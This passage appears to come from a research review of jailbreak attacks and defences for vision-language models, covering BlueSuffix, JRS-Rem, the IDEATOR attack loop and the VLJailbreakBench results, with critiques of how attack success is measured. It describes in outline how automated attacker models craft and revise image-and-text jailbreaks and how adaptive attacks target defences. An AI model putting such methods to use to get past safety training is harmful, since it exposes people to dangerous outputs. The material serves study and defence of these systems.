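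GPT-4o was also the judge in both training and evaluation, so any harmful answers it tends to miss would earn the generator a reward in training and not be counted as harmful in the results. A separate check with Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, supports the main results. On a scale from 0 to 1, LLaVA's answers averaged 0.20 under BAP and 0.03 with BlueSuffix. However, Zhao and colleagues consider this classifier too lenient to detect jailbreaks, because a dangerous answer can be polite. Human ratings of a sample of answers would be a more direct test.

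### Attackers who know the defence

Zhao and colleagues simulated an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, by an attacker who knows every part of BlueSuffix. They applied BAP again to images and texts that BlueSuffix had already cleaned, then passed the results through BlueSuffix a second time. The average ASR on LLaVA rose from 4.65% to 5.64%. The figures for the individual topics correspond to a rise from about 75 to 90 harmful answers out of 1,680, which could be due to chance.

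They conclude that the defence is "highly robust" to this attack. But the attack was BAP with a different starting point, and it did not search for inputs that survive the cleaning, the rewriting and the suffix together. A stronger test would send each candidate through the whole system and use the final answer to choose the next one. BlueSuffix makes this difficult because the diffusion step is random and an attacker can't compute gradients through GPT-4o, but other methods of attack might still work.

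*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) shows how much this matters for text-only models. The defender only has to keep the word "purple" out of a model's output. A filter for improbable text perfectly separated adversarial suffixes from normal prompts, but when the researchers optimised the suffixes to evade the filter as well, the new ones looked more probable than normal prompts. A defence that put a safety instruction before the request also failed almost completely once they optimised the attack with that instruction in place.

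Zhao and colleagues did not test BlueSuffix against UMK, their own group's attack. They point out that UMK needs white-box access, but so do GCG and the two image attacks in their tests. BlueSuffix would probably weaken UMK, since it stopped the two attacks UMK builds on, GCG and the visual attack of Qi et al. A direct test would show whether the combination is harder to stop. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) tests other defences against UMK on the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. UMK's ASR was 97.5% without a defence, about 22% with CIDER and about 13% with ECSO, which replaces the image with a written description. Text-only attacks such as ArtPrompt still had an ASR of 46% to 58% against CIDER and ECSO.

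The tests also leave out attacks that put the harmful request in the image, as FigStep does. Neither the text purifier nor the suffix generator receives the image, so both would process only a harmless-looking sentence. The image purifier removes faint patterns but would probably leave readable text intact. *IDEATOR* (2025), the group's next attack, also uses images with harmful content and first appeared a month after BlueSuffix.

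All these results for BlueSuffix come from the team that built it. Independent comparisons matter because defences can differ so much. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025) tested 13 defences on three models against four attacks and found that their protection was very uneven. Attackers can also use BlueSuffix's training method. In *Defense-to-Attack*, Zhao, Zheng and Ma (2025) trained a suffix generator the same way, but with the reward reversed.

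### A defence inside the model

In March 2026 Wei, Li and colleagues, a group led from Tongji University in Shanghai, argued in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that a jailbroken VLM often recognises a harmful request but still fails to refuse it. Many of the harmful answers they collected contained safety warnings. The model's internal representations of harmless requests, refused requests and successful jailbreaks also formed three separate groups. Gong and colleagues, however, found that harmless and forbidden questions overlap when the words are in the picture. Wei and colleagues drew their groups from requests with openly harmful text, which may explain the difference.

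Their defence, JRS-Rem, corrects the model's internal representation just before it starts to answer. Wei and colleagues first average the representations of 50 jailbreaks and 50 refusals. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a "jailbreak direction" *d*. For a new input, they run the model with and without the image and call the change in its representation Δh. The part of this change that points towards a jailbreak is

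s = Δh · d.

If *s* is more than 0.2 times the length of Δh, they subtract it from the representation *h*:

h′ = h − s · d.

The rest of the image's effect remains, so the model can still use what the picture shows. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, with a generated picture and harmful keywords in each image, the ASR fell from 81.4% to 11.7% on MM-SafetyBench and from 49.8% to 21.9% on RedTeam-2K. On HADES, another set of harmful requests, it fell from 84.9% to 12.4%. Removing an equally large component in a random direction left the HADES figure at 84.2%, which is good evidence that the chosen direction matters. Protection was weaker in a version of HADES where only the image conveyed the harmful purpose, with the ASR falling from 67.0% to 35.3%.

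Wei and colleagues' evaluation avoids two weaknesses of the BlueSuffix tests. They counted an answer as harmful only if at least two of three judges (a keyword list and two safety classifiers) flagged it. They also measured ordinary performance on tasks that require the image. LLaVA's score fell from 32.1 to 31.6 on one such benchmark and did not change on two others.

Their adaptive attack was also more demanding. They gave the attacker full access and optimised a universal image patch through the defended model, with a penalty for triggering the correction. On 100 requests, a patch made without knowledge of the defence had an ASR of 12%. Patches made with that knowledge had ASRs of 14%, 6% and 12% at three penalty strengths. An attacker with more information shouldn't do worse, so the 6% suggests that the optimisation had not found the best available attack. The test is better designed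 than the one for BlueSuffix, but it can't rule out a stronger attack.

Wei and colleagues did not compare JRS-Rem with BlueSuffix, and the published figures for the two defences come from tests with different attacks and judges. JRS-Rem needs access to the model's internal representations, so a customer can't add it to a commercial model, and it doesn't protect against text-only jailbreaks. BlueSuffix can be added to a commercial model and does defend against text-only jailbreaks, but it has to process every request with three other models first. JRS-Rem needs only two extra passes through the VLM before the answer begins.

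## November 2024 onwards: IDEATOR and the benchmark built with it

UMK needs the target's weights, and a key made for one model rarely works on another. The Fudan group's next attack, IDEATOR, needs only black-box access. A second VLM creates jailbreaks from readable text and recognisable pictures, and revises them when they fail. Ruofan Wang led this work too, with co-authors from Huawei and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

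### The attack loop

Three models take part. The attacker, a VLM, receives a harmful goal and writes a text prompt and a description of a picture. An image generator draws the picture. The target VLM then receives the text and the picture and answers. The attacker reads the answer, looks at the picture again, writes a short analysis of what to change and proposes a new text and a new description. After the first round, each round n has the form

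(tₙ, dₙ) = A(Iₙ₋₁, Rₙ₋₁), Iₙ = G(dₙ), Rₙ = V(Iₙ, tₙ),

where A is the attacker, G the image generator and V the target. The attacker's text is t and its picture description is d, while I is the picture and R the target's answer.

Only the attacker remembers earlier rounds. The target treats each one as a new conversation, so an earlier refusal can't make it more cautious.

The attacker needs no special training. In the main tests, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna version of MiniGPT-4 was both attacker and target, and Stable Diffusion 3 generated the images. The researchers chose Vicuna because better-guarded models such as Llama often refuse to write attacks. They list the need for a capable but poorly guarded attacker as a limitation of the method.

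IDEATOR's search has a breadth and a depth. Breadth is the number of separate attempts, each starting from scratch with only the goal. Depth is the number of rounds within an attempt, so a depth of three means a first try and two revisions. The main tests used a breadth of seven and a depth of three, which allows up to 21 tries per request.

### Results on four models

On 100 AdvBench requests, IDEATOR reached an ASR of 94% against MiniGPT-4, compared with 35% without an attack and 66% with the ready-made pictures from MM-SafetyBench. The researchers judged the answers by hand, using much the same criteria as in the UMK tests. Successful attacks took 5.34 queries on average.

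They then sent the texts and pictures made on MiniGPT-4 to LLaVA, InstructBLIP and Meta's Chameleon. Chameleon has a different architecture, which combines image and text from the start. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Target | No attack | MM-SafetyBench | IDEATOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7 | 46 | 82 |
| InstructBLIP | 12 | 29 | 88 |
| Chameleon | 16 | 22 | 75 |

IDEATOR's jailbreaks transferred far better than the optimised images that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. This is probably because any capable VLM can read the jailbreaks' meaning, whereas an optimised image exploits one model's internal representation. However, *IDEATOR* doesn't specify how many of the saved pairs each new target received per request, so repeated tries may have raised these figures too.

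On MiniGPT-4, the ASR was 86% with only the text, 85% with only the picture and 94% with both. The gain from combining them is about two standard errors if the samples are independent. The text result is further evidence against the old belief that text-only attacks fail on VLMs, although MiniGPT-4 was an easy target.

The researchers also tested AdaShield-S, a defence that uses a safety prompt against image-based attacks such as FigStep. The table gives the ASR in per cent before and after they applied it.

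| Attack | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 69 → 37 | 44 → 6 | 11 → 16 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 66 → 37 | 46 → 5 | 29 → 27 |
| IDEATOR | 94 → 84 | 82 → 73 | 88 → 87 |

The results on LLaVA are the clearest evidence that IDEATOR is harder to stop than the other two attacks. AdaShield-S almost eliminated those attacks on LLaVA but lowered IDEATOR's ASR by only 9 points. The 1-point drop on InstructBLIP is weak evidence, because AdaShield-S hardly worked against any attack on that model. The researchers call these tests preliminary, and they did not test IDEATOR against BlueSuffix.

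### How much comes from repeated tries

The 94% depends heavily on the number of tries. The first three rows of the table show the measured ASR on MiniGPT-4 in per cent for different breadths and depths. The last two rows show calculated values for attempts without revisions.

| | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 7 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round each | 45 | 64 | 78 | 85 |
| Two rounds each | 55 | 76 | 87 | 92 |
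| Three rounds each | 68 | 80 | 90 | 94 |
| Calculated: 45% chance on every request | 45 | 83 | 95 | 98.5 |
| Calculated: 75% chance on half, 15% on the rest | 45 | 69 | 78 | 84 |

A single try succeeded on 45% of the 100 requests, only 10 points more than sending the plain requests. The standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so one try may be little better than no attack.

If every try had an independent 45% chance, at least one of seven would succeed on 1 − 0.55⁷, or 98.5%, of requests, but the measured figure was 85%. This suggests that some requests are much harder than others, so after one try fails, another try at the same request is also more likely to fail. The last row shows one mixture of easy and hard requests that comes close to the measurements, though other mixtures would fit too. In an appendix, *IDEATOR* uses the same kind of formula to argue that different types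 of attack add up, again assuming independence. That assumption can overstate the total, as it does by 13.5 percentage points for the seven tries above.

The table also shows little evidence that revising an attempt works better than starting again. Three separate tries reached 64%, and one attempt revised twice reached 68%. Seven separate tries reached 85%, while three attempts each revised twice, nine tries in all, reached 80%. These differences could be due to chance, so it is unclear how much the attacker learns from the target's answers.

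The missing control is a plain request sent as many times as the attack. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 160 plain requests to the text-only model Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each, with a setting that makes answers highly random. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for single answers to the same requests, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries. Repetition alone may therefore match an elaborate attack, though the comparison is approximate because the two studies used different judges.

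Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the number of tries can reverse the ranking of attacks on the text-only model Vicuna-7B. One attack they tested rewrites each request in five separate searches of up to five rounds, much like IDEATOR's breadth and depth. It reached 64%, against 32% for a fixed template with one answer per request. When they allowed each attack at most five answers, the template reached 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

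More tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge mistook 2% of safe answers for successful jailbreaks, independently each time, a request that drew 21 safe answers would have about a 35% chance of being counted as a success. Judging by hand, as the Fudan researchers did, should reduce this problem.

IDEATOR's 94% is not comparable with the 94% that the same paper reports for UMK, because UMK uses a fixed key. IDEATOR generates new material for each request, receives the target's responses and can fail 20 times before it succeeds.

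The results on the 40 requests from Qi and colleagues probably mix the same two measures. IDEATOR's scores of 100%, 88.9%, 93.3% and 66.7% are consistent with counting one result per request (13 of 13, 8 of 9, 14 of 15 and 2 of 3). UMK's scores in the same comparison are percentages of individual answers, with five answers per request.

UMK requires a long optimisation, after which the attacker can reuse the key with almost no extra work. IDEATOR needs no optimisation, but it takes several queries for each new request, and a provider could notice a run of refused requests from one account.

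### VLJailbreakBench

Because IDEATOR's jailbreaks transfer to other models and need no manual design, the group used it to build a benchmark, VLJailbreakBench. Google's Gemini wrote 20 harmful queries for each of 46 subcategories. GPT-4o and Llama 3 then filtered out the harmless ones, leaving 916 queries on 12 topics, from hate speech to malware.

The benchmark has a base set and a challenge set. For the base set, MiniGPT-4 attacked LLaVA-1.5 with a breadth of five and a depth of two, and the researchers kept one successful text and picture per query. For the challenge set, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with its safety settings switched off, attacked GPT-4o mini with a breadth and depth of three, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking handled the revisions. The researchers aimed to keep three successful samples per query for this set and ended with 2,738, which brought the whole benchmark to 3,654 samples.

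They tested 11 VLMs in the versions available in February 2025. The table gives the average ASR in per cent for six of them.

| Model | Base set | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.09 | 19.65 |
| GPT-4o | 8.52 | 46.31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.85 | 72.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 14.85 | 50.22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 20.63 | 71.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.38 | 66.84 |

The stronger attacker greatly increased the failure rates of most models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted almost the whole base set but gave harmful answers to about a fifth of the challenge set. Gemini 2.0 Flash already failed on more than half of the base set, so its failure rate rose less.

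GPT-4o mini's 72% is partly due to the researchers keeping samples that had already worked on that model. They acknowledge that this makes its high score unsurprising. Comparing it with Llama 3.2 11B gives a rough estimate of the effect. Both models scored 14.85% on the base set, but GPT-4o mini scored 22 points higher on the challenge set. Other differences between the models could account for some of this gap.

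GPT-4o mini's score was not close to 100%. A model's answers vary from run to run, so some samples probably succeeded by luck the first time. The judge may also have counted some harmless answers as successful attacks during selection.

Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had three roles: it helped write the challenge set, took the test and judged every model's answers. A judge can distort a ranking even if it is equally accurate on all models. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected score as

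E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as harmful. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because its mistakes differ in kind, one model scores 60% and the other 46%. *IDEATOR* gives no error rates for its judge on the individual models, so small differences in the ranking are unreliable.

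The published results also don't include a score for the 916 queries asked without the attack, which would show how much the attack raises the success rate. This matters most for the milder topics. On the base set, GPT-4o's ASR was 26% for politically sensitive requests and 1% for hate speech. Some political requests in such benchmarks may not be clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten "political activities" requests from a different benchmark against OpenAI's policy and found only one clear violation.

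### Newer models on the same test

In January 2026 the Fudan group tested newer models on the challenge set, 360 samples from JailBreakV and all 5,040 cases of MM-SafetyBench (Ma, Wang and colleagues, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*). The table gives the percentage of safe answers. The last column is the average on four standard benchmarks, whose requests are harmful but not disguised as jailbreaks.

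| Model | VLJailbreakBench challenge set | JailBreakV | MM-SafetyBench | Average under attack | Standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.54 | 98.33 | 94.84 | 97.24 | 92.14 |
| Qwen3-VL | 60.57 | 86.17 | 89.94 | 78.89 | 83.32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.61 | 74.32 | 90.38 | 75.44 | 82.53 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 45.65 | 76.04 | 85.32 | 68.34 | 67.97 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 41.72 | 55.56 | 78.75 | 58.68 | 72.04 |

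(Grok's three scores actually average 69.0, not the published 68.34.)

GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers to about 40 of the 2,738 challenge samples (1.5%), whereas GPT-4o's ASR a year earlier was 46%. The judge had changed from a Gemini model to the open safety classifier Qwen3Guard, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The other four models still gave unsafe answers to between 38% and 58% of the samples, even though Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini had written and selected those samples for an older generation of models. VLJailbreakBench was by far the hardest of the three attack tests for these four models.

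Ma and colleagues write in the abstract that all the models remain highly vulnerable under attack. The vision-language results don't support this for GPT-5.2, which scored 5 points higher on the attack tests than on the standard ones. When they discuss these results, they make an exception for GPT-5.2 but say that every other model became markedly less safe. But Grok's average did not fall either, because good results on MM-SafetyBench offset its poor result on VLJailbreakBench. The abstract also covers text-only attacks, where GPT-5.2 did less well. On the report's project page, Ma and colleagues put worst-case safety under text-only attacks at 82% for GPT-5.2 and 4% for Grok.

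The standard tests and the attack tests contain different requests, and the standard ones include subtle cases such as hateful memes, so a higher score under attack doesn't mean that attacks make a model safer. To measure the effect of an attack, a tester has to send the same requests with and without it.

All three attack tests also use fixed samples. Ma and colleagues left out attacks that query the target and adapt, as IDEATOR does, because generating the images takes too long and gives unstable results. They think it is reasonable to expect GPT-5.2 to resist such attacks too, but a model that refuses every existing sample can still comply with one that an attacker has revised for it.

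### Separating the causes of failure

A VLJailbreakBench sample combines a harmful goal, a way of presenting it and a picture, so a failure doesn't show which of these mattered. In *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (August 2026) varied these factors separately. They combined 272 harmful goals with six ways of framing the request, five kinds of meaningful picture and two ways of delivering the instruction, typed or written in an image. They ran the resulting 16,320 cases on 16 models, with GPT-5 as the judge.

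The average ASR ranged from 2% for GPT-5 to 78% for GLM-4.6V. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9% and Gemini 3 Flash 31%. GPT-5 was judging its own answers, but its low score fits GPT-5.2's result with a different judge. Models from the same family could differ widely, with an ASR of 20% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 62% for Qwen3-VL-Plus.

Three comparisons bear on how attacks like IDEATOR work:

- **Framing** had a large effect. With the goals unchanged, the gap between the most and least effective framing was more than 40 points.
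- **The picture's meaning** had a smaller effect. The ASR was 35% without an image, 37% with a blank one and 48% with a picture of an authorisation document, the most effective kind.
- **Writing the instruction in an image** lowered the ASR from 51% to 41%. Misreading explains little of this, since a gap of more than 8 points remained after the researchers excluded misunderstood inputs.

Tianshi Wang and colleagues' figures show that the choice of goal changed the ASR more than framing did on 14 of the 16 models, although the researchers call framing the dominant source of variation. The two effects are hard to compare because results are likely to vary more across 272 goals than across six framings. Framing did have the largest effect among the things an attacker can change while keeping the same goal.

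The result for written instructions differs from the 2023 results of FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, where putting harmful words in the picture greatly raised the ASR. Newer models may handle such images better. The comparison also differs because the typed instructions in MMJailBench already use a jailbreak framing. The effect still varied by model, from less than 1 point on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to about 50 points on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5.

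These findings suggest that the wording accounts for much of VLJailbreakBench's difficulty. Running its samples with the pictures removed or swapped would test this directly.

### Later attacks on commercial models

Other groups have continued to use one model to attack another. Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, trained the attacker model itself and reported an ASR of about 80% on GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and ByteDance's Seed 2.0. They also reran IDEATOR on GPT-4o with the 1,680 questions of MM-SafetyBench. IDEATOR's ASR was 62% with three rounds, compared with 10% for the benchmark's own pictures, which is independent confirmation that IDEATOR can work on a commercial model.

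Attacks that convey harmful intent only through images also got past the safeguards of recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* that safety training on text does not automatically extend to images.
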